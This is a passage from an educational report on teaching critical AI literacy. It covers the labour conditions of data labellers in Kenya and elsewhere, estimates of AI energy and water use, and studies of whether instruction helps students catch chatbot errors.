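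The same month, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which laid off 1,108 people, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Booth (2026), citing the campaign group the Oversight Lab, reported that many of them trained AI and that they got six days' notice. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of walking away when it should have corrected the harm. The episode complicates any lesson that ends with a call to boycott a contractor, because workers lose the most when a client leaves.

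Fairwork's audits of Sama show that outside pressure can improve working conditions, but only to a point. Fairwork awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and only where it finds sufficient evidence. Sama first scored zero in 2023, then rose to five after making 24 commitments. In 2025 it fell to three, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that it had carried out seven of them. Sama did raise its minimum pay, count compulsory meetings as working time and add mental illness to its policy on workplace injury. But it still offered no permanent contracts, and it "benched" workers between contracts, leaving them unpaid while they waited for a renewal that might not come.

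Workers have also organised. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, and the Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members by June 2026. The association says that CloudFactory, another contractor, now offers contracts of three and six months on new projects. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 35 tech workers went to court over a bill that they say would shield outsourcing firms from lawsuits.

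Students should learn that this problem extends beyond Africa. SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites media reports that GlobalLogic dismissed American workers who had complained about pay and conditions in their work improving Google's Gemini models. It also describes a strike in January 2026 at Covalen, a Dublin firm that does AI training for Meta.

### Specialists and automated feedback

As models improve, people without special training find fewer mistakes in them, so developers increasingly look for lawyers, scientists and programmers. The companies that supply these specialists have grown quickly. Handshake AI's annual revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion, according to AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*.

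The advertised pay can be good. A recruiter promised Katya at least $45 an hour, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. At that rate she would earn Sama's monthly minimum in under six hours. But the pay can drop without warning. Ngo (2025) reported in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that in November 2025 the start-up Mercor ended a project with thousands of contractors on $21 an hour and offered them similar work at $16.

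Developers also use models to do the rating. Once a person has written a checklist like the one for the lease, a model can use it to grade thousands of summaries, which reduces the need for people to compare them one by one. Oxford Economics found that human annotators still had most of the labelling market in late 2025, though its figure includes labelling for medical images and self-driving cars, and the company that published the report sells human labelling.

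The people who did the general work lose out. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value his experience. Most respondents to the Kenyan survey had a bachelor's degree, so this is hard to blame on a lack of education. Some of them could presumably do specialist work if the companies that sell it recruited in Nairobi on the terms they offer in New York.

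### Is it exploitation?

Goodlad and Stoerger describe data work as exploitation. They argue that chatbots need constant human correction because they cannot tell truth from falsehood, and that a vast, badly paid workforce does the correcting while companies sell the result as automation.

Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, defended local pay levels by saying that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If a labelling firm paid several times what a hospital or school does, nurses and teachers might leave to label images. This is a real risk. For *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a moderator who had taught science to university students before he joined Sama. But the argument only counts against paying Californian wages in Nairobi, and doesn't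 justify paying less than a family there needs to live on.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish:

- what workers earn per hour, counting all the time they spend waiting, correcting and training;
- what the same people would earn in the best other job open to them;
- whether employers told them beforehand what they would have to read or watch;
- whether they can complain or join a union without losing their contracts;
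- how much of the price that the AI company pays reaches them.

Sama may well pay better than many of its rivals. Fairwork confirmed that it pays above the legal minimum, and the averages in the 2026 survey were lower than Sama's minimum, although the survey did not adjust those averages for hours. The evidence on workers' freedom to complain is worse for Sama. It has a policy that protects the right to join a union, but workers told Fairwork that they were afraid to use it.

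Even the definition of a "living wage" is disputed. Sama told Fairwork that it followed a standard method named after the economists Richard and Martha Anker, but it left dependents out of the cost of food. A wage calculated this way can be enough for a single worker but too little for one with two children. In WageIndicator's survey, which counted the costs of working from home, two in ten men and no women earned enough to live on.

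Facts alone will not settle whether this work is exploitative, because people mean different things by exploitation. Some think a job can't exploit a worker if it leaves her better off than her alternatives would. Others think it can, if the employer uses her lack of better alternatives to keep an unfair share of what she produces. It helps to tell students before the discussion that they may agree on every figure and still disagree about this.

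### Do chatbots say "delve" because of African raters?

ChatGPT became known for overusing the word "delve". *What Is Critical AI Literacy?* explains this by saying that the word is common in Nigerian business English and that many of the people who labelled data for language models were Nigerian. The essay presents this explanation as fact but names no study. Other versions of the story involve Kenya rather than Nigeria.

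The explanation is possible, because if raters liked "delve", post-training would have made the model use it more. But it requires that people from these countries wrote or ranked answers for the model in question, that they favour the word more than other English speakers do, and that their preference had a larger effect than the training text. TIME's report does not establish even the first. The Kenyans it described were labelling harmful passages so that a safety filter could learn what to block, and those labels do not teach a chatbot which verbs to use.

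Researchers can test parts of the claim. They can count how often an open model uses "delve" before and after post-training to see whether that stage is responsible. They can also show readers in Lagos, Nairobi and Chicago pairs of answers that differ only in that word and ask which is better. To test the whole claim, they would also need to know where a company's raters lived, which companies seldom disclose. Until the claim has been fully tested, instructors should present it as a hypothesis.

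The essay's practical warning holds regardless of where the chatbot picked up "delve". If Nigerians do use the word more than other people, a teacher who treats it as proof of cheating will wrongly accuse Nigerian students more often.

### Making AI and losing work to it

The work that goes into AI and the jobs that AI might take are separate subjects that need different evidence, though courses often mix them. According to Futurism, a 2025 MIT study found that AI could already replace the work of more than 20 million Americans, worth $1.2 trillion in wages. This figure estimates what AI could do. To measure actual job losses, researchers would have to follow employment over several years and rule out other causes. The two subjects overlap for people like Katya, who lost work to ChatGPT and then took a job training a model. In the American survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training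 AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

### How to teach data work

*Reflection AI* suggests that instructors discuss data work whenever a class uses a chatbot, add a note about it to the syllabus, and have students investigate data labellers' working conditions or propose ways to improve them. It also recommends that universities consult Fairwork's scores before buying AI tools. Fairwork members wrote the paper, so they are recommending their own product. The scores are also hard to apply because they mostly cover contractors, while universities buy from companies such as OpenAI and often can't tell which contractors worked on the product.

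*Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, a report by Edinburgh student Ankers Brailsford, shows what this kind of assignment can produce. It describes the supply chain as the root of data workers' suffering and recommends enforced transparency, investment in mental health care and a global rate of pay. It also states that data workers make up over 12% of global labour, which would be more than 400 million of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Goodlad and Stoerger write of millions, while AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that "likely tens of thousands" train the main developers' models. A class could work out whom each estimate counts and which estimates have a source.

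Students can also try rating chatbot answers themselves. An instructor could give each student ten pairs of answers, two minutes per pair, and a page of instructions that doesn't cover every case. Students would choose the better answer in each pair on their own, then compare their choices. Their disagreements will show that the kind of answer a model is trained to give depends on who happened to do the rating. They can then calculate what they would have earned at $15 and at $1.22 an hour, with and without the time spent reading the instructions. Instructors should not simulate the screening of violent material, because the exercise could cause the harm it is meant to explain.

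Workers' own accounts fit well after this exercise. Fairwork includes three short ones, under changed names. David, who had worked at Sama since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts, said that managers controlled even toilet visits. Michael had recently received a pay rise but still borrowed money to get by. Students should read these accounts beside the audit's findings on pay and contracts, because three people can describe what it is like to work under a policy but can't show how common their experience is. A course could also invite someone from the Data Labelers Association to speak by video, and should pay the speaker for the hour, as Fairwork pays the workers it interviews.

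## What should students learn about AI's energy and water use?

Courses cover AI's environmental impact more often than any other downside, but many of the figures they use are old or don't measure what the course is discussing. Teaching materials tend to confuse three quantities: the energy used to train a model, the energy used to answer one request, and the industry's total energy use. Training energy is used once per model, while answering requests uses energy every time somebody asks a question. The industry total includes a lot of computing unrelated to chatbots.

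Figures for AI's energy use vary widely in both size and unit. A 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour (Wh) in six minutes. Utilities bill for electricity in kilowatt-hours (kWh), each a thousand watt-hours. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh.

### Training a model

Developers of the largest models rarely publish how much energy they use, so outsiders estimate it. The research group Epoch AI did so for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It started with 246 million hours of chip time and assumed that each chip draws, on average, about three quarters of its 700-watt maximum. It then multiplied by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion to get about 310 GWh. Since gas turbines supplied most of the power, it estimated emissions of about 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It also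 estimated water use at 750 million litres. The chip hours are the least reliable input because they rest on vague public statements by xAI. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports a Stanford estimate of 72,816 tonnes for the same model, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

Estimates like these cover the final training run, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, could count those too, because two of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, which built the models they studied. Developing the institute's Olmo 3 family used 12.3 GWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes, only 647 of them from the final runs. Post-training the larger model to reason step by step used 17 times as much energy as post-training its ordinary version, mostly because the model had to generate huge numbers of long practice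 answers.

Olmo 3 is far smaller than Grok 4, but the pattern seems similar at the largest developers. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up 10–23% of research computing costs at three AI companies. If the same holds for xAI, developing Grok 4 took roughly four to ten times the 310 GWh used in its final run.

### Answering one request

The best measurement of a single request comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines that run the Gemini chatbot, added cooling and idle backup machines, and divided by the number of requests. In May 2025, the median text request used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Google has an interest in reporting a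 low number, but five independent estimates of the energy used for ordinary chatbot answers fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, according to Bahi (2026) in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates.

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours leaves out training, networks outside the company's control and the user's own device. It is also a median, so half of all requests use at least that much, and Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a small share use a disproportionate amount. Students therefore can't calculate Google's total energy use by multiplying 0.24 by the number of requests.

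Students should treat the carbon and water figures with more care than the energy figure. Google subtracts the clean energy it buys, which lowers its reported emissions to 94 grams per kWh, but the grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams. At that rate, the electricity for one request would emit about 0.08 grams, more than three times what Google counts for that electricity. The water figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations consume.

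*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), by the French developer Mistral AI, counts more sources of emissions and water use than Google's estimate, including the manufacture of servers. It reports 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer. The water figure is over 170 times Google's. Water used by power stations accounts for little of the gap. Including it would only about double Google's figure, at the rate of 1.29 litres per kWh that Morrison and colleagues use for Texas. The rest presumably comes from manufacturing, the model and its location, but Mistral has not published enough detail to separate them. Mistral calls the study a first approximation and gives no energy figure per answer.

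Mistral's best-known figure also combines two of the three quantities. The company lists 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of "training Mistral Large 2", but ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* points out that the figure covers both training and 18 months of use.

### The whole industry

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the standard totals for data centres' electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030.

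These totals include data centres that run email, video streaming and company databases, so calling them "AI's electricity use" is wrong. The consultancy Gartner, whose forecast Bahi cites, expects servers built for AI to account for 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026, or about 175 TWh. That share is rising quickly. In 2025, electricity use grew by 50% at data centres focused on AI and by 17% at data centres overall.

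The same total can sound large or small depending on how it is presented. PBS News' *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026) reports that if data centres were a country, they would rank sixth in power use in 2030. That ranking sounds much larger than "3%", so it is worth giving students both figures.

A Harvard study from November 2026 found that the 400 largest data centres in the United States produced about 28.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, more than Denmark, according to PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026). They used nearly 100 TWh of electricity, generated mostly from fossil fuels, with natural gas the main one according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hyperscale Data Centres Consumed Nearly 100 TWh of Power* (2026). CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* reports that this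 was almost 2% of the country's electricity.

### Thirty requests a day for a year

Suppose a student sends a chatbot 30 short requests every day for a year. At Google's figure, this takes

0.24 Wh × 30 × 365 = 2,628 Wh

or about 2.6 kWh. A typical American clothes dryer uses about 770 kWh a year, so it gets through 2.6 kWh in an average day and a quarter. The water comes to 2.8 litres by Google's count and 493 litres by Mistral's. An average French person uses 150 litres a day, so even the higher figure equals only a little over three days of ordinary use.

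The result depends heavily on the kind of request. The table shows results for the same 30 requests a day, using the central estimates and ranges in Bahi's database.

| Kind of request | Wh per request | kWh per year | Share of a dryer's yearly use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 3.7 (1.8–11) | 0.5% |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 51 (12–370) | 7% |
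| Task given to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 1,640 (660–3,180) | 213% |

The larger figures are also the least certain. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. The agent figure comes from one person, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He reports in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* that he typed 1,138 requests, about 20 a day, and that the agent processed 3.2 billion tokens to carry them out.

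Agents use so much energy because they call the model again at every step, and each time the model goes back over everything in the conversation so far. Hausfather's average request used 2.9 million tokens, of which 96% were old text that the model read again and only 0.4% were text it wrote. To convert tokens to energy, students can use the rates in Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*: 39 Wh per million tokens read again, 390 per million new ones and 1,950 per million written. If the remaining 3.6% counts as new text, one request takes about

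109 + 41 + 23 = 173 Wh

which is close to Hausfather's own estimate of 150. However, no company has disclosed how much energy rereading takes. Couch assumes a tenth of the energy of reading new text. If it is a hundredth, the answer falls to about 74 Wh, and if it is a quarter, it rises to about 335.

Energy use also varies between users. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh and Couch's about 41 Wh, because Hausfather ran large data analyses with several agents at once. Thirty agent tasks a day would be heavy use even for a programmer, and few students are likely to run that many. A class can replace the 30 with its own numbers, using the free online calculator that accompanies TokWatt. In the calculator's example day of 27 tasks, one agent task uses 85% of the energy. Students who find a similar pattern in their own logs will learn that they can't estimate their energy use well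 by counting requests.

### Is individual use trivial?

Some writers argue that students shouldn't worry about their chatbot use at all. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its energy use by 1%. Hausfather agrees that the usual chatbot figures are about right, but says they no longer describe how people like him use AI. Even so, he estimates that a year of his own use of AI agents emits 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 2% of the average American's footprint.

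Others care more about total use and where data centres are. Google's experience supports their view. The energy used by its median request fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, but in 2025 the company's electricity use rose by 37% and its water use by 34%, to about 41 billion litres, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its emissions rose by 18%, largely because of manufacturing AI hardware.

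The local effects of data centres can be serious. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines to power the data centre that trained Grok 4, and University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two thirds of new American data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas already short of water, and that local campaigns got 20 projects cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. It estimates that American data centres directly consume 64 to 72 billion litres of water a year. Generating their electricity took about 800 billion litres in 2023, often in a different place.

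A data centre that saves water may need more electricity. Google cools with water partly because doing so saves energy, but it plans to use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce. A company can therefore reduce its water use by using more electricity, or the reverse, so students should ask for both figures.

The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but when a utility has to build new lines and power stations, other customers may pay for them. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter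 of the increase to data centres, but some analysts blame flawed forecasts instead.

Both sides can be right. Students usually explain this by saying that small amounts add up, but short text requests add up to surprisingly little. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. At 0.34 Wh each, that is a constant draw of about 14 megawatts, while the first phase of one data centre Meta is building will have a capacity of 1,700 megawatts. The IEA likewise calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 1% of the electricity data centres use now.

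Most of the total therefore comes from other things, including training, video, agents and computing unrelated to AI. Agents could also raise individuals' energy use. As an illustration of scale, not a forecast, Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks and asked a chatbot 20 short questions a day, the computing would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026.

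The local effects depend on where companies build data centers and how they power them, so a student who sends fewer messages does almost nothing for the people living near the turbines in Memphis. Hausfather thinks the source of the electricity matters most, because running his agents on largely clean power would cut their emissions by roughly 90%. Students should learn that they have more influence over that source as voters, or as members of a university that buys AI, than by prompting less.

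### Old figures in university guidance

University College Cork's *Critical AI Literacy*, a guidance page for staff and students, shows how old figures remain in use. It cites a University of Massachusetts study for the claim that training "a single AI model" emitted more than 626,000 pounds of carbon, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. The page doesn't date the study or give a figure for a single request.

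The five-car figure comes from a study that Emma Strubell, a co-author of *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, led in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. It covers an automated search through many possible designs for a language model, not a single training run of one design, and comes to about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Developing Olmo 3 emitted 15 times as much, and the two estimates for Grok 4 are about 256 and 542 times as high. Using the five-car figure for today's largest models therefore greatly understates their emissions.

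Older figures for a single request are usually too high for current systems. A 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT request at about 3 Wh, roughly ten times the current figures. Another widely cited estimate, for the older model GPT-3, was half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. Google's figure is 0.26 millilitres, although the older estimate also counted water used to generate electricity. The older estimates may have been reasonable at the time. If Google's median request used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as it did a year later, it used nearly 8 Wh in May 2024.

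An instructor who relies on old figures may understate the energy and water used in training and overstate the amounts used in chatting, and students may conclude that their own questions are the main problem. Guidance pages would stay useful longer if every figure came with its date, the model, and what it leaves out. For example, a page might read, "In May 2025, the median text request to Google's Gemini used 0.24 Wh, not counting training." Readers in 2028 could then see that they need a newer figure.

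### MIT's proposal to show the cost of each model

MIT's committee suggests providing environmental estimates for each model on Parley, the campus platform, and encouraging people to use models with a lower impact. It also wants the university to tell people the financial cost of using AI and to audit its own AI footprint as far as it can. The committee admits that the environmental impacts are hard to quantify because companies keep the data private and because the impact of training has to be spread over all the requests a model ever answers.

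Parley is a good place to try this because it offers models from several companies and charges by the token, so it already has the token counts needed to estimate energy use. It could show users an estimate for each task they have just run, which would make the difference between a short question and an agent's work much clearer than an average per request would. MIT could measure electricity use directly for models it runs on its own computers.

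Estimates for commercial models would be rough. Hausfather notes that Anthropic has published no energy figures per request or per token, and one of the three methods he used infers energy from prices. If Parley used that method, its environmental label would only repeat the financial one in different units. A better label would show a range and state the method. Even a rough label could help people compare models, since Mistral AI found that impact is roughly proportional to a model's size. Experiments could test whether students would choose differently after seeing such a label.

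## Does instruction help students catch AI's mistakes?

Lessons about AI can change how students write prompts and how they explain a chatbot's errors. There is much less evidence that lessons help students notice wrong answers, and few researchers have tested this directly. In the most direct experiment, reading a short text about ChatGPT's limits made school students reject more right answers but not significantly more wrong ones.

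### Two ways to misjudge a suggestion

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Researchers can measure each as a fraction:

over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

under-reliance = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) traces both ideas to 1997 research on automation, where they appeared as misuse and disuse. Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so a student may say she distrusts chatbots and still copy their answers.

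Suppose a chatbot gives a student ten suggestions, five right and five wrong, and she accepts four of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance (the share of wrong suggestions she accepts) is 60%, and her under-reliance (the share of right suggestions she rejects) is 20%. She has made six good decisions, accepting four right suggestions and rejecting two wrong ones. An instructor then warns her about hallucinations, and from ten more suggestions, split the same way, she accepts three right ones and two wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen to 40%, which the instructor could report as a success. But her under-reliance has risen to 40% and she has still made only six good decisions, so she has become more suspicious but no better at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones.

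The even split between right and wrong suggestions makes this change in her behaviour look better than it would be with a good chatbot. If only 10 of 100 suggestions were wrong, the same change would reduce her good decisions from 76 to 60. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A nursing student who rejects a right answer about a dose may spend five minutes looking it up, while one who accepts a wrong answer could harm a patient. Outside an experiment, a student can usually check a suggestion before deciding, which is what most instructors want students to learn.

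It is easy to misread results that leave out the denominators. Zheng, Hao and colleagues, in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 182 students at Johns Hopkins University who used ChatGPT during quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. This was in autumn 2023, and nobody had given them a lesson on AI's errors for the study. The researchers concluded that the students did not over-rely on AI, partly because more of them failed after ignoring good advice than after following bad advice. But ChatGPT gave good advice far more often, so students had more chances to ignore it. Their table of 315 conversations shows that students followed 30 of 56 wrong answers, or 54%, and ignored 81 of 212 right and relevant ones, or 38%. Both problems were common. (A model labelled most of the conversations, and it agreed with human labels in a little over 85% of the cases the researchers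 checked, so the percentages are approximate.)

### A text that made readers more suspicious

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian school students in their final year to read one of two texts. The short text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The full text also explained how ChatGPT predicts text, described its limits with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on prompts and sensible use. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

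They then solved eight mathematics puzzles from a competition for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong in half the cases, and students had to decide whether to use it. In one puzzle, four children are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old. Siiri's age plus Emma's is divisible by five, and so is Siiri's plus Rita's. The task is to add Siiri's age to Ivi's. Siiri must be 12, because 12 + 3 and 12 + 8 are the only sums divisible by five, so Ivi is 14 and the answer is 26. ChatGPT's solution gave Siiri's age as 14 and used an age of six, which is not on the list. Of the 36 students, 21 accepted it.

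Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and all but two students accepted at least one. Over-reliance was 48.7% among those who had read the full text and 55.9% among those who had read the short text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under-reliance was 36.8% with the full text and 19.1% with the short text, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in forty. Across right and wrong suggestions combined, readers of the full text decided correctly on 57.2%, and readers of the short text on 62.5%.

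The paper's title states a firmer conclusion than its data support. With 19 students in one group and 17 in the other, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had rushed through the intervention text, which may have made the groups less comparable. They call for larger experiments but doubt that these would find a big effect.

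Two results suggest that students were rejecting answers without having found the flaw. Students who rejected ChatGPT's solution then chose from four other answers. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong solution, they chose the right answer 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones. If they had used the extra time to find errors, they should have done better on both right and wrong suggestions.

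Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. Earlier research showed that people who see an algorithm make a mistake may avoid it even when it is right, but they argue that a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. Over-reliance did fall by seven points, and a sample of 36 is too small to show whether that fall was real, so general aversion remains a plausible explanation. They advise future designers to tell students where a model is reliable as well as where it fails, which makes sense whether or not aversion explains the rise.

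Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru describe two of them. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In a 2021 experiment, a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated systems in earlier experiments differently from ChatGPT. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues tested language models and found that a simple reminder to verify the answer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

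### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, then practised in small groups. In each activity they predicted whether a given prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did pupils who had not attended the workshop.

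Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half contained the information the chatbot needed, and the other half left out something important and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Pupils could use the prompt or write their own, judge the chatbot's answer, ask a follow-up question, and then write an answer in their own words.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
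| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest difference was that the workshop group asked follow-up questions roughly twice as often. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also matched the quality of the prompts more closely. Among workshop pupils who had accepted a poor prompt, those who asked more follow-up questions wrote better final answers, but this was not true of the other pupils. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may have taught pupils to act on doubts they already had.

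Like the student with ten suggestions, the workshop group accepted fewer poor prompts, but also slightly fewer good ones. To separate general suspicion from the ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory. It compares how often a person accepts good prompts with how often they accept poor ones, and is zero if the two rates are equal. The workshop group averaged 0.53 and the others 0.28, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pupils with a higher d′ got better scores, so the ability matters even if the workshop did not clearly improve it.

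The design allows other explanations for the result. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have already differed in science ability. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The comparison group had no alternative lesson, so some of the benefit could have come from two extra hours with a chatbot. The study supports the claim that practice makes pupils question a chatbot more, at least for two days. It provides little evidence on whether they would catch an invented citation, because Clerc and colleagues deliberately did not include checking facts against outside sources in the workshop or the test.

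### University studies of prompting and checking

The largest randomised trial at a university tested a related skill, writing prompts that help students learn instead of just producing the answer. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, assigned all 1,024 students in a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four activities, and 431 completed every stage. To get full marks for a prompt, students had to tell the chatbot to act as a tutor, give their level, include the code or error message, say what they didn't understand, tell the chatbot what not to reveal, and ask for a particular method such as hints.

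One group read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. Another read comics in which a student wrote good prompts. A third read the same comics but chose each part of the prompt from three options. The last group chose each part and then wrote it in their own words, with automatic feedback. Before the lesson, students averaged about 24% of full marks.

| Activity | Median time | Gain straight afterwards | Gain six weeks later |
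|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a reminder | 0.9 minutes | 8 points | 6 points |
| Reading worked examples | 3.1 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
| Choosing the parts | 11.1 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 36.9 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

Reading for three minutes produced most of the immediate gain, but much of that gain disappeared by the end of term. Students who wrote their own prompts kept more of it. The six-week results are more trustworthy because students took that test on paper in an examination hall, whereas they took the earlier tests at home with chatbots available. All four groups had some instruction, so the trial cannot show how much students would have improved without any.

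The trial did not measure whether students noticed errors. A student who asks for hints may learn more when they are correct but still believe them when they are wrong. Final examination scores averaged between 67% and 71% in the four groups, with no significant difference, so better prompts did not clearly improve programming. Xiao and colleagues could rule out a large effect on scores but not a small one.

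In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) studied prompting and checking together by following 36 graduate students, some with computer science degrees and others from business, through a US data analysis course in spring 2025. Students used an AI assistant built into Google Colab, which recorded what they did. They worked on short tasks in class before any instruction, and on longer homework assignments after the instructor had demonstrated the assistant.

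The researchers counted how often students took or missed opportunities to use the assistant in each useful way. After the demonstration, students took more of the opportunities to write a good prompt, with an average improvement of 30%. They still missed more than half of the opportunities to ask the assistant to criticise its work or explain code or a bug. Ma and colleagues infer that students need guided practice and feedback to learn evaluation, but they did not test this. They also did not compare the results statistically. Students had 15 minutes for the early tasks and two weeks for the later ones, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

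In one recurring error, the assistant had no access to the column names in a student's data, so it made some up, and the program stopped with an error message. The instructor had demonstrated this limit, but one novice still kept telling the assistant not to use columns that didn't exist, pasted in the error message each time, and eventually gave up. An experienced student looked up the real name, "#total_players", and put it into the code. The error message showed both students that the output was wrong, but the novice did not know how to find out what was right. Many mistakes in an essay or a statistical analysis produce no error message, so a novice would have even less help in finding them.

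### Learning why models make mistakes

Students may judge AI better if they understand why it fails, but the studies so far have tested only their understanding. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had first-year students at a Finnish university train a small language model in a web browser, using a tool called the Little Language Machine that runs on an ordinary laptop. Students choose or upload text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and within minutes the model's output changes from random characters to something closer to sentences. They can stop training at any point, ask the model to continue a phrase, and see how more text or more training changes the result.

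In tests before and after this homework, students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text. Of the 222 who took the second test, 162 had also completed the first test and the activity. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Answers that Pope and Tedre classed as misconceptions, such as blaming a failed web search or a bad translation from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

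The study had no comparison group, and the students had just spent a week on an exercise about training data when they were asked about errors again, so some may have repeated what the exercise emphasised. Many wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short, which is true of a tiny model trained for a few minutes but doesn't explain well why a commercial chatbot trained on trillions of words makes errors. Blaming web search for errors is also less of a misconception now that the leading chatbots do search the web.

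The activity probably taught students the useful fact that a model's output depends on its data. Pope and Tedre call it a pilot study. The obvious next experiment would give half the students the activity and the other half a reading of the same length, then ask all of them to find errors in a chatbot's work.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Experiments on adults show that a wrong AI answer can strongly influence people even when they are free to ignore it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people deliberately hand a task to a tool but keep control of the reasoning, as with a calculator.

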